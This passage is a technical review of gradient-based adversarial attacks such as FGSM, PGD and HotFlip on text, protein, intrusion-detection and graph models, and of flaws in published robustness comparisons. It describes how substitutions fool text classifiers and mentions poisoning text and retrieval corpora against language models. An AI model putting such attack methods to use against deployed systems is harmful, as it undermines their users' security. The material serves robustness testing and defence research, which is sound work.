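DeepFool was no better overall, and on the longer reviews it was worse for all three classifiers. It stops just after it crosses the decision boundary, so rounding can easily bring the text back to the original side.

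On the LSTM with IMDB reviews, TextBugger outperformed projected FGSM while changing fewer words (6.9% compared with 9.0%). But the two attacks did not have the same options. TextBugger can misspell a familiar word, which can turn it into one outside the model's vocabulary with an embedding far from the original, while projected FGSM can only choose words from the vocabulary.

Another way to get back to text is to use a trained decoder. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) trains an encoder that turns a text into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into tokens. The attacker applies FGSM to the vector and decodes the result. The output always consists of real tokens, but ε limits only the change to the vector, not how many words the decoder changes or what the new text means.

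### HotFlip and the substitution score

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, score every possible substitution with the gradient, mainly for models that read text one character at a time. The input is a one-hot vector for each position, with a 1 for the character that is present and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

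(gradient for b) − (gradient for a)

For a model with embeddings, this equals the score g·(e′ − e) from the example, because the one-hot vector only selects a row of the embedding table. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the score in this second form to poison text so that a model trained on it performs worse.

One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for every replacement at every position. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to run the model once per substitution. For a text of 40 words and a dictionary of 10,000, that means about 400,000 runs to choose one substitution.

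Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They let it change up to 10% of the characters, but it needed to change only 4.18% on average to cause a misclassification. Even when they required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic of an article about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

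The changes affected people much less than the classifier. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones. A reader can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, but a character-based network may represent it quite differently from the original word. After the attack changed "local" to "loral", the nearest word in the classifier's internal representation was "moral".

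### Where the score misleads

As with edge flips, the gradient can give the wrong sign for a large jump. Suppose the loss in the two-number example curves downwards along the second coordinate, with a second derivative of −2. For the FGSM step at ε = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.12 and the true rise is 0.11. For the replacement B, the predicted rise is 1.2, but the loss falls by 0.24.

The score also tends to be higher for distant tokens, because it grows with the length of the jump as well as with how well the jump lines up with the gradient. A linear estimate is least reliable for these tokens.

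An attacker can guard against this by using the score only to make a shortlist and then running the model on each candidate. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which attacks the encoders that search engines use to match documents to queries, points out a problem with the version of this search that picks positions at random. If it finds no improvement at one position, it may later pick that position again and test the same candidates. Once every position has failed, it repeats the same tests indefinitely. The paper's method instead draws the shortlist from all positions at once.

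Adding the scores for separate substitutions does not always predict their combined effect either. A classifier of restaurant reviews might correctly label "not good" as negative. Changing "not" to "very" makes the phrase positive, and so does changing "good" to "bad". Making both changes produces "very bad", which is negative again.

HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each substitution. It also uses a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts and continues from the most promising ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a greedy search, which keeps only one, was less effective, especially at making the classifier confidently wrong. Papernot's pseudocode computes the gradient only on the original review, so it can't account for interactions between substitutions.

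If a network's gradient is uninformative, the score is too. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) deliberately gave a sentiment classifier misleading gradients. With the original classifier, 31.7% of the texts needed only one replacement to change the prediction. With the manipulated one, HotFlip typically wasted its first replacement on the first word, and 31.4% of the texts needed two. This mild form of gradient masking slowed the attack but did not stop it.

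Some tests use only the size of the gradient to decide which word to change. Gao and colleagues compared this method with scores that measure how the prediction changes when a word is removed or replaced. All the methods then misspelled the chosen words in the same way, with up to 30 edits. Across eight datasets, the gradient method reduced a word-based LSTM's accuracy by an average of 16% of its original value, compared with 63% for the score based on replacing a word. The published numbers for one dataset contradict each other, and the gradient method's average would be 21% if the accuracy reported for that dataset is correct.

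They conclude that the gradient is not a good measure of a word's importance. But the gradient's size measures only how sensitive the loss is to moving the word's embedding in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and a misspelling may move the embedding in another direction. In this LSTM, nearly every misspelling turns a word into the "unknown" token, so a fairer test would have multiplied the gradient by the difference between that token's embedding and the word's own, as in HotFlip.

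### Replacements that change the correct answer

Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review may change the classifier's answer, but it also changes the correct label. The altered text is therefore not an adversarial example.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words, they allowed a replacement only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out replacing very common words such as "the" or swapping one form of a word for another. Under these rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, from 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. In some reviews that were negative overall, replacing "good" with "terrific" or "nice" with "wonderful" changed the prediction.

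Character changes succeeded far more often than this, partly because the attacks followed different rules. A high success rate for an attack on words therefore means little unless the researchers also checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

Computer programs are a stricter test of whether a change preserves meaning. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that detect malware from its sequence of API calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Each call is one of 314 possible tokens. To keep the malware working, the attacker may add calls but not remove or change any.

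Adding calls at random evaded an LSTM in 22.97% of cases. Adding calls chosen with the gradient evaded it in 100% of cases when the attacker had access to the model, and in 99.99% when the attacker computed the gradient on a substitute model. The gradient attacks also added far fewer calls. Adding a call is at least as large a step as replacing a word, but the gradient was still clearly useful here.

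### Noise that never becomes text

Many papers that report using FGSM on text perturb the embeddings without converting the result back into tokens. An attacker who can only type a message can't make such a change. The perturbed embeddings are still useful as a stress test, or as noise for training a more robust model.

A model can be robust to small changes in an embedding but not to token substitutions, or the reverse. In the example with ε = 0.1, the allowed region around the original embedding contains neither A nor B. The model might be correct throughout that region and still fail on B. It might also handle every real token correctly but make a mistake somewhere in the region.

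Miyato and colleagues introduced adversarial training on word embeddings in 2017, but their method can't generate adversarial text, as *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020) points out. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricted the perturbations to directions that point towards other words in the vocabulary, so a person can interpret each one as a possible substitution.

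Ebrahimi and colleagues compared Miyato's method, adapted to characters, with training on real substitutions. They then attacked each news classifier with HotFlip.

| Training | Error on clean text | HotFlip success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training with noise on embeddings gave some protection, but training with real substitutions gave much more. The comparison favors the last row, where training and testing used the same kind of attack. Even so, HotFlip succeeded on more than two-thirds of the texts.

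*Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) trains a detector of Bengali hate speech on FGSM-perturbed embeddings with ε = 0.1, to make it robust to typos and disguised spellings. It uses FGSM rather than PGD because FGSM halved the training time. But a typo can replace a token with others whose embeddings are far away, so resistance to small embedding noise is only indirect evidence that the detector can handle typos.

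*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses the gradient itself instead of its signs, scaled to a total length of 0.01. FGSM with ε = 0.1 makes a much larger change. It shifts each number in an embedding by 0.1, so an embedding with 768 numbers, a common size, moves a distance of 2.8, about 280 times as far.

### Protein models

The tokens can also be amino acids. In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore (2025) tested protein language models that predict whether a mutation causes disease. These models estimate how probable the normal and mutated protein sequences are, and a large difference suggests that the mutation is harmful. The study used FGSM with ε = 0.01 to perturb the embeddings of both sequences.

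For mutations linked to cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease, AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one of the paper's graphs and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another, which used the full data. Zhan and Moore do not explain the difference. For mutations linked to irregular heartbeat, AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78.

They describe this as a test of "near-identical sequences", but the sequences themselves did not change, and the perturbed vectors almost certainly represent no amino acid. A tester could instead try every real single substitution, since there are 20 standard amino acids and a protein with 500 positions therefore has only 9,500 of them. Some would change whether the protein works, so the tester would need to know the correct answer for each, as with "good" and "bad".

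Zhan and Moore also placed ten trainable vectors in front of each sequence and optimised them to cause errors. They report that the targeted version of this attack did more damage than FGSM, lowering AUC by up to 10 percentage points. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the 18-point fall under FGSM in the first cardiomyopathy graph. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the attack changed only the added vectors or the model's parameters too. If it changed the parameters, it was not an evasion attack on a fixed model.

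### A transformer that transmits sentences

*Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that encodes a sentence, sends it over a noisy radio channel and reconstructs it at the other end. The attacker can alter the numbers inside the transmitter, for example through a compromised software component. A perturbed embedding doesn't have to match any token, because the attacker acts after the system has looked up the embeddings.

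They first trained versions of the system with FGSM, PGD and FGM (which here uses the gradient without taking its sign), all with ε = 0.3 at the embeddings. Without this training, the system did much worse under FGSM and PGD attacks. All three kinds of training made it more robust, though FGM training sometimes did worse under stronger attacks. This may be because FGM makes smaller changes. It limits the total length of the change to 0.3, while FGSM moves each 128-number embedding a distance of 3.4.

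A second set of tests used PGD at three places in the transmitter. The measure was BLEU-1, roughly the share of reconstructed words that match the original sentence. The results below are for a system without adversarial training, tested on speeches from the European Parliament.

| Place of attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.71 |
| Encoder output | 0.10 |
| Compressed signal before transmission | 0.96 |

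Slim and colleagues predicted this order without running an attack by computing, at each place, a linear estimate of how much an FGSM step would raise the loss. The estimate was highest at the encoder output and lowest at the compressed signal. The gradient was therefore a good guide to where the system was most vulnerable, though it would not have identified which words an attacker should type.

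Their PGD used an unusual step size of 1, larger than the budget of 0.3. Starting from the original values, the first step after projection is the same as an FGSM step. Each later step again moves every number to one of its two limits, so the attack can't reach values in between. It might therefore have missed more harmful perturbations that an attack with smaller steps would have found.

Training on attacks at the encoder output raised the score under those attacks from 0.10 to 0.64, but lowered the score under embedding attacks from 0.71 to about 0.27. Training on embedding attacks improved both scores.

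The same approach failed when Slim and colleagues replaced the sentence decoder with a sentiment classifier. Three of the four trained versions gave every sentence the same label. Their accuracy was about 50% before any attack, compared with 83–88% for the ordinary classifier. Slim and colleagues suspect that a budget of 0.1 or less would have avoided this. A classifier that always gives the same label loses no accuracy under attack, so a tester who looked only at the drop in accuracy would rate these three as perfectly robust.

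## What must be checked before a difference is put down to the architecture?

A network can do better than another under FGSM without having a more robust architecture. Its gradients may be misleading, the input scales may not match, or the two networks may differ in their training or in the features they rely on. A few extra experiments can often distinguish these explanations, and most take little effort. Skipping them is risky. In published tests on graph networks, the ranking of models changed once researchers designed a separate attack for each one.

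### Three intrusion detectors

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a random forest, an LSTM and what they call a convolutional neural network (CNN). Their dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, has 1.23 million flow records from a network of smart devices, each either benign or one of 11 types of attack. The table shows accuracy on about 246,000 test records.

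| Attack | ε | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and his co-authors blame the forest's collapse on the sharp thresholds in its decision trees, and they recommend CNNs for intrusion detection. But the model they call a CNN has six fully connected layers of 256 units each and no convolutional layers.

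The LSTM hardly acts as a recurrent network either, because it reads all 30 features of a record as a single time step. An LSTM's memory normally starts at zero, so at the first step the forget gate multiplies zero and has no effect. This setup therefore can't test Raj and colleagues' suggestion that the forget gate might filter out small perturbations.

The comparison is therefore between two feedforward networks that also differ in learning rate, dropout and batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside the network during training). The fully connected network leads by 10 to 17 points at ε = 0.01, but the LSTM leads by one to four points at the larger values of ε. The article reports only one random seed, so the small gaps might disappear if the networks were retrained.

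### Why did the forest collapse?

A random forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues computed the perturbations on the fully connected network and applied them to the forest. At ε = 0.01, FGSM lowered the network's score by less than four percentage points and the forest's by 73. The transfer can't have overstated the forest's vulnerability, because the best direct attack on the forest would do at least as much damage. But it is odd that the perturbations hurt the forest so much more than the network they were computed on.

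The forest's scores suggest that it labelled almost everything as benign. Benign records make up 26.9% of the test set, so always answering "benign" would give 26.9% accuracy and an average F1 of 0.114, with each class weighted by its size. The forest's results at ε = 0.01 were 26.8% and 0.116. (The article's text instead describes benign classification as having failed almost completely, which is hard to square with these numbers.)

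One possible explanation is that attack tools produce very regular traffic. The forest may have learned narrow ranges around those values and treated everything outside them as benign. Almost any small shift would then hide an attack, whether or not it followed a gradient.

The features may have made this worse, because they include the flow ID and the timestamp. In a staged recording, the time of a connection can reveal its label. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would move a connection by about 14 minutes, perhaps out of the attack period. A flow ID often contains the addresses of the two machines, which could also reveal the label.

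Retraining the forest without the flow ID and timestamp would help settle the matter, and so would shifting its inputs by random amounts of the same size. Raj and colleagues tested random noise but give no accuracy figures for it.

The article also reports scores labelled CLEVER. The actual CLEVER method estimates how far an input must move before the model changes its answer. The article's formula only averages the distances between pairs of records in the same class. It doesn't involve the model, so the scores can't help rank architectures.

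The study still shows that near-perfect accuracy on clean data does not guarantee robustness. Both neural networks were vulnerable, with accuracy below 30% under PGD at ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.01, the fully connected network withstood both attacks better than this particular LSTM did, but none of these results is evidence about convolution or recurrence.

### Comparable budgets and valid inputs

The same ε should mean the same change for every model, but it did not for E-GraphSAGE and Anomal-E. Raj and colleagues used one scaling for all three of their models, which avoids this problem. However, they describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of the feature range even though they had standardised the features. If a feature's standardised values run from −1 to 19, 0.01 is only 0.05% of its range. This description could mislead anyone comparing their figures with another study's.

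The altered inputs must also be ones that could occur, and a test of evasion should change only the malicious ones, because an intruder usually has no control over other people's traffic. Raj and colleagues perturbed benign traffic too, and both neural networks' performance fell most on that category. A model could look fragile in such a test and still catch most real intrusions.

### Random noise and larger budgets

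A random-noise control moves every feature by ε, as FGSM does, but picks each direction at random. If noise does about as much harm as FGSM, the gradient adds little, and the model either is fragile in most directions or has a misleading gradient. A tester can also try many random perturbations per input. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) points out that if this search finds adversarial examples the standard attacks missed, those attacks need improvement.

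Finding no failures in random trials is only weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Some researchers skip this control because they claim robustness only to gradient attacks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. When criticised, its developers had replied that random noise and gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. But a threat model should limit what the attacker can change and know, not how the attacker searches. Anyone who can add a perturbation computed from a gradient can also add a random one.

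Testers should also raise ε until the model fails almost completely. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) states that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. An untargeted attack should eventually push accuracy further, towards zero, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can turn any input into an example of another class. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is probably stuck.

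*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that its defended model passed this test, since unbounded attacks succeeded every time. The loss on FGSM examples also rose steadily with ε. A loss that falls at large ε may only mean that the single step has overshot, so testing for near-total failure also requires an iterative attack.

### Iterative and transferred attacks

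PGD with several random starts should be at least as effective as FGSM against each model. When it isn't, the tester should first suspect a fault in the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search, even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. Keeping the best point found during the search fixes this.

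PGD may also stop too early. Pintor and colleagues mention two defences whose developers tested them with only 7 and 10 steps. Later work showed those tests to be misleading. Pintor and colleagues propose a simple check of whether the search has finished. If the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss, the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

Two other tests can be run on a small sample of inputs before the attack. The first counts inputs whose gradient is exactly zero or can't be computed. The second measures the loss at 100 random points very close to each input. If the loss varies by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow. Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may still succeed against a model that passes all their tests.

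The attacks are worth combining input by input. If PGD fools a model on 50 of 100 inputs and FGSM fools it on five others, the model's accuracy under attack is at most 45%, not the 50% measured with PGD alone.

A transfer attack is a further check. If perturbations computed on another model do more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack is failing to find some adversarial examples, often because of gradient masking.

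### Exhaustive flips and the choice of loss

When inputs can only be on or off, the tester can try every single flip on a small sample. For one flip, this finds the exact worst case, even if gradients are masked. For larger budgets, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), make the most harmful flip, then search again for the next one. This is not guaranteed to find the worst combination, but it was usually their most effective attack on individual nodes.

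The loss should also match the decision that the attacker wants to change. With three or more classes, the usual cross-entropy loss can prefer a change that leaves the answer correct. Suppose an attacker can choose between two flips, with these results:

| | Correct class | Class B | Class C | Cross-entropy loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After flip 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
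| After flip 2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.97 | −0.07 |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy loss chooses flip 1, and the model still gives the right answer. Flip 2 has a lower cross-entropy loss but changes the prediction to class B, and an attacker who uses a margin loss chooses it. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used margin losses in their attacks.

### Seven graph defences under adaptive attack

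An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular model and its defences. Mujkanovic and his co-authors categorised 49 papers on robust graph networks and found that almost none had used such attacks. They then chose seven defences of different types before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each.

The score measures how much accuracy a model retains as the attacker changes more edges. It is 0 for a model that does no better than a network that ignores the graph, and 1 for a perfect model. The table shows the results on Cora ML for attacks made on the whole graph after training.

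| Model | Main idea | Attack designed for the plain GCN | Attack designed for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | Graph convolutional network without a defence | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GNNGuard | Weakens links between dissimilar nodes | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features | 0.36 | 0.23 |
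| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between dissimilar nodes | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph | 0.27 | 0.21 |

All seven defences look better than no defence under the attack designed for the plain GCN. Under adaptive attacks, which are designed for each defence, three do worse than the plain GCN and one ties with it. GNNGuard drops from second place to seventh. Adaptive attacks lower robustness scores by 40% on average across all the tests.

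Some defences took little effort to break. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, the similarity filter discussed earlier, took about half an hour, and one on SVD-GCN took three days. SVD-GCN keeps only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix, which removes the effect of most single edge flips and makes the gradient unstable.

To get a usable gradient, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the simplified version of the original matrix fixed and added the attacker's flips to it, each multiplied by an estimate of how much of the flip the simplification would preserve. They used this substitute only to find the flips, which they then tested on the full defence. Accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker could change 5% of the edges.

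No single attack could have ranked these models fairly, because they have different weaknesses. In the strongest attacks on individual nodes, deletions made up 14% of the changes for GNNGuard but only 2% for the plain GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences, but they warn that passing it proves little. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the test had left out the graphs designed to attack it.

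### Making a graph transformer differentiable

In a graph transformer, every node can usually exchange information with every other node, whether or not an edge connects them. Information about the edges often enters the model through positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph. Many of these encodings have no gradient with respect to the edges, so gradient attacks don't work on them without modification.

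*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) presents differentiable versions of five graph transformers. One of them, Graphormer, uses the edges in two ways. It adds a learned vector to each node according to its number of links, and it adjusts the attention between two nodes by a learned number that depends on how many steps apart they are. Graphormer looks up both in tables indexed by whole numbers, which have no entries for fractional values such as 3.4 links.

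Foth and his co-authors fill the gaps as follows.

1. Let every possible edge have a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Add up the weights at each node. For a total of 3.4, mix 60% of the vector for three links with 40% of the vector for four.
3. Treat each edge as a road of length 1 divided by its weight, so that a full edge has length 1 and a missing edge is infinitely long.
4. Find the shortest route between each pair of nodes and mix the two nearest table entries in the same way.

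When all the weights are 0 or 1, the result is identical to the original Graphormer. The attack takes 125 gradient steps on the weights, draws 20 ordinary graphs from them and keeps the most harmful one.

The third step is a problem for one-step attacks. Suppose two nodes are four edges apart and the attacker gradually adds a direct edge between them. At a weight of 0.1, the new edge has length 10, so the old route is still the shortest. The new edge shortens the distance only once its weight exceeds 0.25. Its weight in the original graph is 0, so the gradient there shows no effect on distance. A single-gradient attack would therefore score new edges only by their effect on the number of links. An attack with many steps can reach the weights at which distances begin to change.

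Which architecture looked more robust depended on the data. On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs, the transformers were consistently more robust than message-passing networks at small budgets, but on fake-news data a plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

CLUSTER also shows why a random control is useful. Random edge changes did substantial damage there because each graph has only one labelled node per cluster, and disrupting those nodes can do a lot of harm. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the task. On a set of Reddit discussion threads, random changes never worked well, even when the random search could run the model as often as the gradient attack did.

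One transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust on the fake-news data. But on the Reddit threads, perturbations transferred from a GCN hurt SAN more than the attack designed for it. Foth and colleagues suggest their approximation may have made SAN's gradient noisy. The same problem could have made SAN look more robust than it was elsewhere, although they also tried transferred attacks there.

Training can also change how models rank in robustness. Graphormer was among the least robust models after ordinary training, but after adversarial training it was much more robust than a GCN trained the same way.

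### Eight graph networks under poisoning

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared eight architectures without special defences, using Nettack and a second attack, Mettack, which changes edges to lower accuracy on the whole graph. The table gives accuracy for five of the networks, averaged over ten runs. APPNP and AirGNN are diffusion networks, which spread information over longer distances, and SGC is a graph convolutional network without nonlinear functions between its layers.

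| Graph | Attack | GCN | SGC | GAT | APPNP | AirGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Mettack, 5% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| Cora | Nettack, 2 changes per target | 65.6% | 68.1% | 81.6% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| PubMed | Mettack, 5% | 76.6% | 80.4% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| PubMed | Nettack, 2 changes per target | 28.3% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 30.0% |

On Cora, AirGNN ranks first under Mettack, and GAT ranks first under Nettack. Wu, Cui and colleagues recommend diffusion networks, including AirGNN, for their strong resistance to attack, but AirGNN's 30.0% on PubMed is a serious exception.

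The low GCN figure in the same row is hard to explain by architecture. SGC kept 74.6% accuracy and the GCN only 28.3%, although SGC is almost the same as Nettack's linear surrogate and so should be an easy target. Under Mettack, SGC's accuracy on PubMed rose from 79.1% without an attack to 80.4% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges, so that result is little evidence of the model's robustness.

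The ranking also depends on whether robustness is measured by accuracy under attack or by the drop in accuracy. Wu, Cui and colleagues call GraphSAGE highly vulnerable, and its accuracy on Cora was low, at 60.3% under the strongest Mettack setting. But it started at 66.2%, and its loss of 5.9 points was the smallest of all eight networks, compared with 8.9 points for AirGNN.

All these attacks were poisoning attacks, so the results show how well each architecture learns from a damaged graph, not how it would respond to an attacker who used the trained model's gradient. They therefore can't confirm or contradict a ranking under FGSM.

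### Reasons to keep FGSM

FGSM takes little enough compute to run on every model at every perturbation budget. One pass over the ACI-IoT-2023 test set takes about 246,000 gradient computations. PGD with 40 steps takes almost 10 million, and ten random starts would raise that to nearly 100 million.

FGSM without a random start is easy to reproduce because it has no step count, step size or stopping rule to choose. Two teams using the same model, inputs, labels, loss, ε and clipping should get nearly identical results, as long as the model isn't random. PGD results can differ because of any of these extra settings.

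FGSM finds badly broken models quickly. At ε = 0.05, it pushed both neural networks in the intrusion test below 60% accuracy. Accuracy was even lower under PGD, but the FGSM results were enough to show that these networks were unsafe against input changes of this size.

FGA, the single-gradient attack on graphs, is useful for similar reasons. Mujkanovic and colleagues started with it when they attacked SVD-GCN because it let them try out an idea quickly before moving to a slower attack.

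### What to report

A paper that uses FGSM to compare architectures should give:

- the layers each model actually contains, the number of time steps it reads and the spread of results over several training runs
- the exact formula, including the loss, the label and any clipping
- ε on the model's input scale and, for a few features, in real units such as bytes or seconds
- the features, nodes or tokens that the attacker could change, and whether the altered inputs could really occur
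- the share of inputs with a zero gradient
- accuracy at each ε under random noise, FGSM, PGD with restarts and a transfer attack, all on the same inputs
- for a detector, the share of altered malicious items that it still catches

If space is short, the accuracies under the different attacks are the most useful results to report, because they let a reader spot a misleading gradient without rerunning the model.
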